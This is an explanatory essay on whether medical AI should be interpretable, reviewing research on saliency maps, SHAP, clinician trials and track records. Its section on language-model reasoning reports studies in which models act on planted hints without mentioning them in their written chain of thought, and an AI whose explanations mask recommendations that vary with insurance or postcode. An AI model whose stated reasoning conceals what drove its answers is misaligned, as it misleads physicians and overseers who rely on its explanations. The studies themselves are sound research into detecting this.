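An average patient scores about −2.2, a risk of 10%. A very low diastolic blood pressure (the second number in a reading) can add a full point, which would raise an otherwise average patient's risk to 23%. Suppose the physician can see that the extra point comes from the blood pressure, and remembers that the cuff did not fit. She would obviously measure again. A physician who sees only "23%" has less reason to think of the cuff. The model's track record does not help, because it comes from patients whose readings were mostly correct.

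In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) use the title phrase to mean that a practitioner looks at why a model made its recommendation, considers how those reasons bear on their own judgement, and then decides whether to revise that judgement. In their main example, a doctor favours one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, learns that the patient's ethnic group has a higher genetic risk of a disease that the doctor had overlooked, and changes the plan.

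With an opaque model, the same doctor would have to either overrule a tool that is usually more accurate or give up a considered judgement without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues think that a doctor who gives it up loses some integrity by acting against their own convictions. They also think practitioners can learn from a model's reasons. A nurse who suspects a cardiac arrest but cannot say why might learn from the model which breathing pattern to look for next time.

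Lim and colleagues claim only that critical engagement is a benefit of transparency, which hospitals should weigh against any loss of accuracy or speed. In an emergency, the delay from thinking through a model's reasons may outweigh the benefit. They do not claim that transparency is necessary for the justified use of medical AI, or that transparent tools are better overall. They also count a post hoc explanation as transparent only if it closely matches how the model works, and they accept that such a match may be impossible for the opaque models most worth using.

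The ethnicity example is less convincing than it looks. The genetic evidence changes the doctor's mind, and an unexplained recommendation could also have prompted a search for it. Chan calls this using the AI as a co-pilot. The model's reason makes the search much shorter, but that is a smaller benefit. A model's reasons can also mislead. A physician who trusted the pneumonia model's reasons might have concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

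Funer (2022), in *Accuracy and Interpretability*, argues more generally that statistics describe groups, so there is always a gap between them and an individual patient. To close that gap, a physician has to know which factors the model used, how it weighted them and what it left out. Funer accepts that accuracy may be enough when a decision depends mostly on uncontroversial statistics, as in detecting skin cancer from images, or when a treatment is low-risk and reversible. Understanding the model matters more when deciding whether a patient is capable of giving consent, or whether to continue life support.

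A physician can get part of what Funer wants from a list of the tool's inputs. For example, a physician who knows that Tempus ECG-AF uses only the ECG recording, age and sex can tell that its result doesn't take into account the two weeks of heart monitoring a patient had last month. But the list doesn't show how much weight each input received. To learn that, the physician would need some insight into the model.

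Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, go further and argue that a less accurate tool may sometimes be better for patients. An accurate output does not help patients if physicians ignore or misread it, and experts are particularly likely to reject an algorithm's advice when they find it opaque. In a study the paper cites, some pathologists did not think an AI had to be very accurate, because they only wanted it to point out suspicious areas for them to examine themselves.

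In the earlier example of two cancer tools, the opaque tool detects 90% of cancers and the interpretable one 85%. Suppose that physicians act on 90% of the opaque tool's correct alerts and 98% of the interpretable tool's. Among 1,000 people with cancer, physicians would then act on correct alerts for 810 with the opaque tool and 833 with the interpretable one. At these detection rates, the interpretable tool leads to action for more people with cancer whenever physicians act on the opaque tool's correct alerts less than about 94% as often as on the interpretable tool's.

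London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard say the same of a blanket preference for accuracy. But their argument is compatible with London's demand for trials that measure patient outcomes. It amounts to a prediction that interpretable tools will sometimes do better in such trials. The prediction could be wrong, for instance if physicians also become more willing to follow an interpretable tool when it is mistaken. Researchers have begun to test how explanations affect physicians' decisions.

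### Giving patients reasons

Chan opposes most uses of opaque tools on the grounds that physicians owe patients effective care that respects their dignity and autonomy. Chan argues that physicians cannot provide such care unless they can explain the diagnosis and the treatment. A patient who gets bad news may refuse to believe it, and an explanation can remove doubts that would otherwise delay treatment. A patient facing severe side effects is more likely to continue treatment if the physician can explain why it was the right choice. Chan also cites the American Medical Association's code of ethics, which gives patients the right to ask questions about their condition and have them answered.

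Blackman and Veerapen reply that physicians often treat patients without this kind of explanation. Some diseases are idiopathic, meaning their cause is unknown. Physicians reach other diagnoses by ruling out the alternatives. By some estimates, as many as two in three patients have a symptom that is never explained. Blackman and Veerapen found nothing in the literature about such diagnoses undermining informed consent, and they suspect a double standard for AI. However, they reject the popular comparison between opaque AI and MRI scanners, which would help their argument, because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics.

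The reply does not distinguish between explaining why a patient is ill and explaining why the physician thinks so. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin similarly distinguishes between explaining how the world works and explaining how a model works. A patient whose irregular heartbeat has no known cause can still see it on the recording, and a patient diagnosed by exclusion can ask which tests ruled out other diseases. An opaque tool gives a label without any such evidence.

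A physician can still give a statistical reason, such as that 19% of patients flagged by Tempus ECG-AF went on to develop atrial fibrillation. That seems a good enough reason to offer someone a heart monitor. A similar statistic would be a poor reason to tell someone that they have cancer, but a biopsy would normally come first, and the physician could then use its result to explain the diagnosis.

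Patients may also care less about explanations than Chan assumes. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard mention a study in which citizens' juries were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

Blackman and Veerapen argue that an AI's explanation of its treatment recommendation is either unnecessary or useless. A clinician who has other grounds for choosing the treatment can use those to explain the choice to the patient, and a clinician who has none could not assess the AI's explanation. Their argument leaves out the doctor in Lim and colleagues' example, who would not have thought of the genetic risk on their own but could check it once the model had pointed to it.

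Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, focus on patients' values. They imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live long enough to see her granddaughter's birth in six months. Her physician, Bob, would have chosen chemotherapy, but an opaque algorithm recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort. The algorithm is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health, and on average it gets better results than physicians alone.

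Bob cannot tell why the algorithm recommended palliative care. It may have treated chemotherapy as unlikely to keep Alice alive for six months, in which case she might well agree with it. Or it may have treated chemotherapy as likely to work but given more weight to the discomfort, in which case she would probably disagree. If Bob follows the recommendation, he may impose a trade-off that Alice never accepted, but if he ignores it, the tool is useless. Muralidharan and colleagues call this problem "machine paternalism".

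Muralidharan and colleagues think patients need to understand why an option fits what they care about. It would not be enough for the recommendation to suit Alice's values, or even for her to have good reason to believe that it did. They compare relying on such a recommendation to trusting a physician who tells a patient, in effect, "I have known you for thirty years, so trust me". The physician may be right, and the patient may know that the physician usually is, but the physician has still taken over a decision that belongs to the patient.

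Muralidharan and colleagues think transparency is neither necessary for this kind of justification nor always sufficient. Suppose an accurate explanation shows that the algorithm recommended palliative care largely because the patient plays badminton. Badminton could be a stand-in for something relevant or a quirk of the training data, and knowing about it does not help the patient decide whether to have chemotherapy. They propose a second AI that would give reasons a patient could accept or reject, whether or not the first AI had used them. It might give the reason that chemotherapy would cause Alice moderate discomfort, though it would also give her six more months. Alice could answer that the birth matters more to her than avoiding the discomfort, and choose chemotherapy.

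*Critical Engagement*, which Schaefer and Savulescu also co-wrote, is warier of this idea. In it, Lim and colleagues compare a system that produces justifications to a skilled speaker whom a doctor hires to defend every decision, including the bad ones. Patients would have little reason to believe such a speaker. Lim and colleagues are more hopeful about the badminton case and suggest that it could lead to a useful conversation about how active the patient is, though a doctor could ask about that anyway.

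A simpler remedy would be for the tool to report forecasts without ranking the treatments. If it gave Alice's chance of surviving six months with and without chemotherapy, and the likely side effects, she could apply her own values. A track record could show whether such forecasts were reliable. Muralidharan and colleagues consider limiting AI to medical facts. They reply that systems such as IBM's Watson for Oncology were already sorting treatments into recommended and not recommended, but the fact that hospitals were using such systems is not a reason to use them. They also reply that people may want a justification for factual outputs, but they leave open how much that would matter.

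### Can other methods do the same work?

Separating forecasts from rankings would address one worry about opaque tools without making them less opaque. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that we should approach the subject this way, by addressing the underlying worries directly. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technical feature provides it. She adds that people tend to want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. In her view, people who complain of a "black box problem" mistake the lack of one possible solution for the problem itself.

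Krishnan also thinks that knowing what caused an output is different from knowing what justifies it. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper quotes a comparison with someone who, when asked to justify an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. This is a fair objection to some explanations of neural networks, but it has less force against the pneumonia model, whose terms are the sort of thing a physician would give as reasons.

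Discrimination is Krishnan's most convincing example. If a tool detects a disease in 85% of the men who have it but only 70% of the women, anyone who compares its outputs with the outcomes for each group can find the difference. Blackman and Veerapen add that biased data are as much a problem for interpretable models.

But the comparison depends on accurate outcomes. If physicians often fail to diagnose a disease in women, a tool that learns from their diagnoses will miss the same women, and checking it against those physicians' records will count the misses as correct. The asthma case raised a similar problem. The outcomes were recorded correctly, but they reflected the care that patients had received. Reading the model might help in such cases, and so might a study that tested every patient independently. Krishnan is right that interpretability is not the only way to find such faults, but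 somebody has to carry out the alternative. Krishnan also says the paper does not make a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, likewise treats interpretability as a means but reaches a more favourable conclusion. Grote thinks opacity matters when it hinders efforts to ensure that a model works for new patients, or makes it harder for clinicians and machines to make good decisions together. Grote compares post hoc explanations, reliabilism and models that are interpretable by design, and finds the last most promising.

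### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

If an interpretable model is as accurate as an opaque one, even a modest benefit from interpretability is a reason to prefer it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report Rudin's claim that simpler models can perform about as well as deep neural networks when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure, and developers have prepared them carefully. Interpretable models may even become more accurate, because developers who can see what went wrong can process the data better next time. Rudin would allow an opaque model in high-stakes decisions only after someone had shown that no interpretable model could be as accurate.

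Caruana and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They compared several methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger set of hospital records, where the task was to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. As before, each figure is the chance that a method ranks a random pair of patients correctly.

| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
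| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Sum of curves | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Sum of curves, with pairs of features | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many small models into one that is too complicated to follow. The best readable model beat both on pneumonia and practically tied with LogitBoost on the hospital records. Logistic regression, an older and simpler readable model, came last on both tasks, so how well a readable model performs depends on which one the developers choose.

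The table does not include a neural network. On the same pneumonia data, the networks of the 1990s had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02, slightly more than the best readable model's lead of 0.014. On the project's other dataset, the network's lead was 0.09, but that comparison did not include the newer readable models.

The readability of the model for the hospital records is also debatable. It has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues accept that this is too many for experts to examine carefully, but they argue that fewer than 100 usually matter for any one patient. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the most important terms were counts of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. A physician can follow that, but would still have to work out why the patient had been hospitalized so often.

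Blackman and Veerapen offer a mathematical argument on the other side. Take all the models that could do a task. The interpretable ones are a subset of these, so:

best accuracy among interpretable models ≤ best accuracy among all models

Requiring interpretability can therefore never raise the best attainable accuracy, and it may lower it. This is correct, but the best interpretable model can still be as accurate as the best model of any kind, which is all that Rudin needs. Developers also cannot identify the best possible model. They have a limited number of cases, and a very flexible model may fit chance patterns in those cases that do not recur in new patients, so a more restricted model can do better in practice. Blackman and Veerapen accept that this happens with particular models, but point out that developers can guard against it in other ways, such as testing on data they held back.

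The results in the table date from 2015, and opaque models have improved a great deal since then. The results also come from records made up of named features. Lim and colleagues say that a more recent interpretable model of the same kind, the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction, performs very well. For images, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard say that Rudin and Joanna Radin cite several neural networks that developers made more interpretable without losing much accuracy. But an ECG trace or a scan consists of thousands of numbers that mean little individually, so a model can't use a sum of readable terms unless someone first extracts meaningful features.

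The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model probably differs from task to task, and manufacturers are in the best position to measure it. Under Rudin's rule, a company that wanted to sell an opaque tool would first have to show that no interpretable one could match it. Nobody can try every possible model, so the company would have to make a serious attempt at an interpretable one and report how the two compared on the same patients. Hospitals would then know how much accuracy, if any, they would give up by choosing the interpretable tool.

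## Do explanations help physicians spot wrong outputs?

If an opaque tool is more accurate than any interpretable one, a hospital may decide to use it and show physicians a post hoc explanation with each output. The hospital hopes that physicians will overrule the tool when they see a bad reason. This can work only if the explanation reflects what the model did with the patient's data and the physician recognises the reason as bad.

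### How a saliency map is made

Suppose a neural network gives a chest X-ray a score for pneumonia. The simplest kind of saliency map measures how much that score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. If S is the score and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, then:

saliency of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

The program calculates this for every pixel and colours the ones with the largest values.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and 20 of those studies used a method called Grad-CAM. It starts from one of the network's last layers, where the X-ray has become a stack of coarse grids. Each grid has high numbers wherever the network has detected a particular pattern. The program works out how strongly the pneumonia score depends on each grid, and uses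 the answers as weights:

heatmap = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Here A₁ is a grid and w₁ is its weight. The program then stretches the result over the X-ray. If the grids are 7 by 7, each cell covers about a fiftieth of the image, which is why these heatmaps show blurry patches of colour.

A saliency map shows which areas of an image influenced the network's output, but not how the network used them. A highlighted patch over the left lung looks the same whether the network detected an infection or an old scar. Rudin, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, says that saliency maps do not "explain anything except where the network is looking". Surgeons made a similar complaint in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, where one said the map did not show whether the AI was confident.

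The pixel method can also miss things that matter. If either of two shadows is enough for a high score, fading one barely changes the score, so both may look unimportant. A map may also highlight surgical staples or pen marks that happened to appear alongside disease in the training images. That could be a useful warning that the model relies on them, but according to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, saliency maps rarely separate what drove a prediction from what merely accompanied it.

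### How a Shapley explanation is made

SHAP divides a prediction among the input features by adding a patient's details one at a time. For example, a hypothetical tool that uses only age and heart rate might predict a 6% risk on average and a 14% risk for a particular patient.

| Details taken from this patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Age only | 9% |
| Heart rate only | 7% |
| Age and heart rate | 14% |

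Adding age first raises the risk by 3 points, and adding it after heart rate raises the risk by 7. The Shapley value for age is the average of the two, 5 points. Heart rate adds 1 point if it comes first and 5 if it comes after age, so its value is 3. The two values add up to the 8-point difference between this patient's risk and the average.

With n features, the value for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

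The sum covers every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the prediction when only the features in S come from the patient. Twenty features form more than a million sets, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of sets. Most models also can't run with an input missing. The program fills the gaps with typical values or values from other patients, and may run the model on combinations that no real patient has.

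Even exactly calculated SHAP values don't show how the prediction would change if an input were corrected. In the example, age and heart rate together raise the risk by 4 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits those 4 points equally between them. A simpler model that always added 5 points for this age and 3 for this heart rate would get the same explanation. Suppose the heart rate was recorded wrongly and was really average. Correcting it would lower the simpler model's prediction to 11% and the original model's to 9%. A physician who sees only "age +5, heart rate +3" can't tell which drop to expect.

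*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a mathematical proof that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. Oh still defends post hoc methods because scientists can use them to generate hypotheses that they then test. A physician deciding about one patient today usually has no time for such testing.

### What happened when the AI was wrong

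In 2023 the computer scientist Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read real cases of respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI they were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model and from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw heatmaps. The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73% baseline, in percentage points.

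| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. This made the fault visible, but the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that the clinicians had lost (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Heatmaps might therefore help a little, but they clearly did not solve the problem.

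A clinician could catch this fault only by noticing that the bright areas lay outside the lungs and then concluding that the prediction deserved less weight. The asthma term in the readable pneumonia model was much easier to question, because it was labeled and visibly lowered the predicted risk.

The most encouraging result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions. Every radiologist saw the same AI score for each image, and a random half also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them.

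Hatherley and colleagues cite this study as evidence that saliency maps help experts tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, quoting its statement that experts with explanations were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. That statement is only half true of the radiologists, who followed more of the correct outputs with heatmaps (82.1%, versus 72.4% without) but overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8%, versus 57.7%). The improvement in overruling came from a separate experiment, in which factory workers inspected circuit boards.

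The radiologists' sensitivity was 90.4% in both groups, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that, among the 43 healthy X-rays, there were about 10 false alarms with heatmaps and about 14 without. They also imply that the AI was wrong on only five of the 50 images. That is too few to show that heatmaps made radiologists worse at catching errors, and Senoner and colleagues report no statistical test of that difference. But the gain in accuracy doesn't show that the radiologists understood the AI better. Anything that made them more willing to agree with a tool that was right on 45 of 50 images could have had a similar effect.

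### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Ud Din and colleagues searched the literature on explanations up to November 2025 and found 34 studies that explicitly measured clinicians' decisions, 23 of which reported an improvement. But 33 of the 51 studies in the review had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

Several of those eight are much less favourable. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were for the worse. In another, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In a third, 45 emergency physicians saw heatmaps during their normal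 work, and the heatmaps did not change their diagnoses.

Studies that report an improvement with explanations often cannot show whether explanations help physicians spot errors. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with heatmaps, but the study had only three radiologists, who had already read the same scans without heatmaps. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the AI's advice was correct.

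Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations make clinicians safer when the AI is wrong. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Of the two designs that helped, one showed clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar past cases. Neither relied on an ordinary heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that these designs work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted area. This is plausible, but the two studies had only 10 and 16 participants.

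Explanations may also matter less than other factors. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed research on four factors, including explainability, and found the most consistent effects for whether the AI was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI.

### Do explanations reassure without informing?

Boris Babic and colleagues, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, call post hoc explanations "fool's gold". They argue that these explanations rationalise an output, satisfying physicians' wish to engage with it without helping them understand it. In one study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, explanation methods gave reassuring results even for untrained models. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger that clinicians will trust wrong advice because its explanation is persuasive.

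Interviews show how this could happen. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, clinicians who treat heart disease liked SHAP, often because its explanations agreed with their own experience. One approved because the blood marker ranked highest was the one they would have guessed. Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is. Such agreement may be a sign that the model is sensible in general, but a model that gives the usual marker the most weight can still be wrong about a particular patient.

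Developers can even build this agreement into the explanations. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, used a relative of SHAP to explain the insulin doses that a neural network recommended. Some explanations conflicted with medical knowledge, for example by treating a rise in blood glucose after an insulin cut as a reason for a lower dose. The researchers therefore constrained the calculation that produces the explanations. The explanations' top ten factors then included 80.6% of the factors that experts considered most important, up from 58.6%.

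The constraints changed the explanations, not the network that recommends the doses. If the network did treat some high glucose readings the wrong way round, the original explanation would have revealed a fault that the corrected one hides. The corrected explanations are better only if the original ones misrepresented the network, and we can't tell whether they did from agreement with experts.

He and colleagues also tested the system on eight clinicians and 40 cases. The clinicians' average dosing error was 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the AI's dose, and 0.89 with the dose and its explanation. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose across the same three conditions, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 on a ten-point scale. In ten further cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with scrambled ones, which reduced the system's benefit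 and sometimes reversed it, especially for junior clinicians. So the clinicians did use the content of the explanations, but this did not reliably protect them from false ones.

Physicians' own opinions are a poor guide to whether explanations affect them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw some cases with no advice, some with other doctors' doses, some with an AI's dose, and some with the AI's dose and a list of the factors that most influenced that dose. The AI's dose shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the explanation and 85 with it. How useful the doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how closely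 they followed the explained advice.

No one knows the correct dose for these patients, so the experiment measured influence rather than accuracy. The explanation might have persuaded some doctors to follow good advice and others to reject bad advice, with the two effects cancelling out. Some participants said that the listed factors made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues note that if an AI is valuable because it finds patterns physicians do not see, an accurate explanation of those patterns may seem implausible to physicians.

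Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations can mislead, but argue that critics ask too much of them. Human experts also give reasons that do not match the process in their brains, yet other people rely on those reasons. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. In one study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed, which Hatherley and colleagues regard as a useful kind of understanding. They add that physicians can combine an explanation with information about who built the tool, what data they used and where it tends to fail.

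The comparison with human experts works best when a physician can check the reason given. If a colleague says that a shadow near the heart looks like fluid, the physician can look at the shadow and disagree. A heatmap over the same spot gives the physician no claim to check. Hatherley and colleagues mention another limit, using the example of a manager who turns down a project for lack of money but really has a different motive. Lack of money may be a good justification, but finding more money would not change the manager's mind. Similarly, if an explanation attributes a high predicted risk to a blood pressure reading, a physician who corrects the reading may find that the prediction hardly changes.

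These objections don't refute their more modest claim that post hoc explanations are useful in some conditions. That claim also fits the trials better than the view that such explanations are worthless. Hatherley and colleagues suggest safeguards such as making physicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's, or showing several explanations instead of one.

The trials mostly tested approximate explanations of opaque models, which clinicians saw for one patient at a time. None tested the approach of Caruana and colleagues, who found the asthma and chest pain patterns by reading a whole model at leisure before anyone used it on patients. The trials therefore do not support giving up on interpretability altogether, though critics of AI regulation sometimes treat the failure of heatmaps as a reason to do so.

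### Is a language model's written reasoning an explanation?

Large language models can produce explanations in ordinary sentences, which seem much easier to check than a heatmap. Many now write out steps toward a solution, called a "chain of thought", before answering. This text may not accurately record how the model reached its answer.

Researchers test whether a chain of thought is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that, when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Much stronger models have since replaced these two and may have different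 rates.

Physicians may not see the chain of thought, because many products show only the final answer and a short justification. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) studied 10,506 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models had followed a misleading hint, and found that the chain of thought and the final answer can differ in whether they acknowledge the hint.

The same problem appears in medicine. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) write that models that interpret images often produce plausible reasoning that does not reflect how they reached the answer. They propose a way to test for this on chest X-rays. The Prompt Index's *Faith vs. Plausibility in Medical LLM Reasoning*, a summary of tests on three commercial models, says the models could follow wrong hints without clearly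 acknowledging them. Physicians and laypeople also rated the explanations, and their trust did not always match how faithfully the explanations reflected the models' reasoning.

According to a reply to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, these tests use hints so simple that a model can act on them without writing anything down. When a problem is hard enough that the model needs written steps to solve it, the text may be more informative. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) draws the same distinction for medicine. A model may need written steps to work out a mysterious illness, but when it recognises an obvious abnormality on an X-ray, it may add an explanation only because it has learned to. The lower rates on harder questions do not refute this, since a hint is no harder to follow on a hard question. But even necessary steps can leave something out.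 *The AI Black Box* gives the example of an AI whose explanations look appropriate for each patient, while its recommendations as a whole vary with patients' insurance or postcode.

A model's written reasons can be of some use to a physician who doesn't know whether they caused the answer. If the reasons cite a guideline, the physician can read it. The reasons then serve as an argument for the answer rather than an explanation of the model. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

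When most of the physicians rating a question thought at least one source supported the model's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. The table shows what physicians did when they disagreed with the model and either they or the model was right.

| | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Model right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
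| Model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Sources that seemed to support the model's answer helped physicians accept good advice, but also made them much more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers had supporting sources. Physicians already persuaded by the model may have judged its sources more generously, even though an instruction to judge the sources separately from the answer appeared above every rating.

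## Does a good record hold for new patients, places and versions?

Explanations do not reliably help physicians catch a tool's mistakes, so a physician who uses an opaque tool depends heavily on its track record. But the record comes from past patients, often at other hospitals, and sometimes from an earlier version of the tool. Whether the record applies to the next patient depends on how many similar patients it includes and what has changed since the tests.

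### What 300 correct results can prove

Suppose a tool has made no errors in 300 cases. If its true error rate is e, the probability of 300 correct results in a row is (1 − e)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − e)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so e ≈ 1%

For n cases without an error, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n when n is large.

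The generality problem arises again if the next patient is on dialysis, as 15 of the 300 were. The tool was right about all 15, but the upper limit on its error rate for that group is about 18%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take correct results for 300 dialysis patients. If one patient in twenty is on dialysis, researchers would have to test the tool on about 6,000 people.

The other 285 results count as evidence too if dialysis makes no difference to the tool. That is hard to judge for an opaque ECG tool, because kidney failure can alter the recording and nobody can see which parts of it the tool uses.

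The same arithmetic applies if the 15 are the only patients with the disease. A perfect score on 300 cases would then be compatible with a sensitivity of 82%, because nearly all the patients were healthy.

These limits assume that the 300 cases are a random sample of the patients the tool will be used on. If they aren't, testing more cases of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate for a different group of patients.

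### Ways a record can mislead

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* describes several causes. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the model receives the same facts in a different format. Wealthier people with different health problems may move into a poor district. A celebrity's diagnosis may prompt many more people to get tested. If most of them are healthy, the tool's positive predictive value will fall, as it did between the clinic and the screening programme in the invented example.

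Some differences between patients are easy to foresee, such as the growth plates in children's bones. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, cite classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages whose specificity fell sharply on X-rays of children's wrists. They also cite a review in which most radiology models lost at least some accuracy when tested on outside data. Predictions about treatment have the same problem. 2 Minute Medicine's *Machine learning prediction models fared poorly when used across clinical trials* summarises work by Chekroud and colleagues, who used data from five international trials and found that models did badly outside the trial they were trained on.

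A model may also score well by using incidental features of the data. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote describes a study of neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such details can separate sick from healthy patients when the two groups' X-rays come from different places. A model that relies on them still scores well on held-back images from the same places, and the fault appears only when the model is used at a hospital that takes or labels its X-rays differently.

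A tool can be accurate overall but work badly for one group of patients. If it is right for 60% of a group that makes up 5% of patients, and for 97% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still about 95%. Toma and Yusupov cite chest X-ray models that missed disease more often in underserved populations. Separate results for each group would show this, but only if the group includes enough patients.

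The reference labels may be wrong as well, and treatment can change the outcome a tool is supposed to predict, as intensive care did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. If a tool correctly warns of an infection and early antibiotics prevent it, the warning will look like a false alarm. A false alarm can also look correct when the label depends on what physicians do, and the best-known example is a tool for predicting sepsis.

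### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies records software to many US hospitals, released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that when the model compared a random patient with sepsis to a random patient without it, it gave the higher risk score to the patient with sepsis 76% to 83% of the time.

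Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The figure there was 63%, where guessing would give 50%. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which sepsis occurred, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so physicians would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model also added little to what physicians were already doing, since it picked out just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

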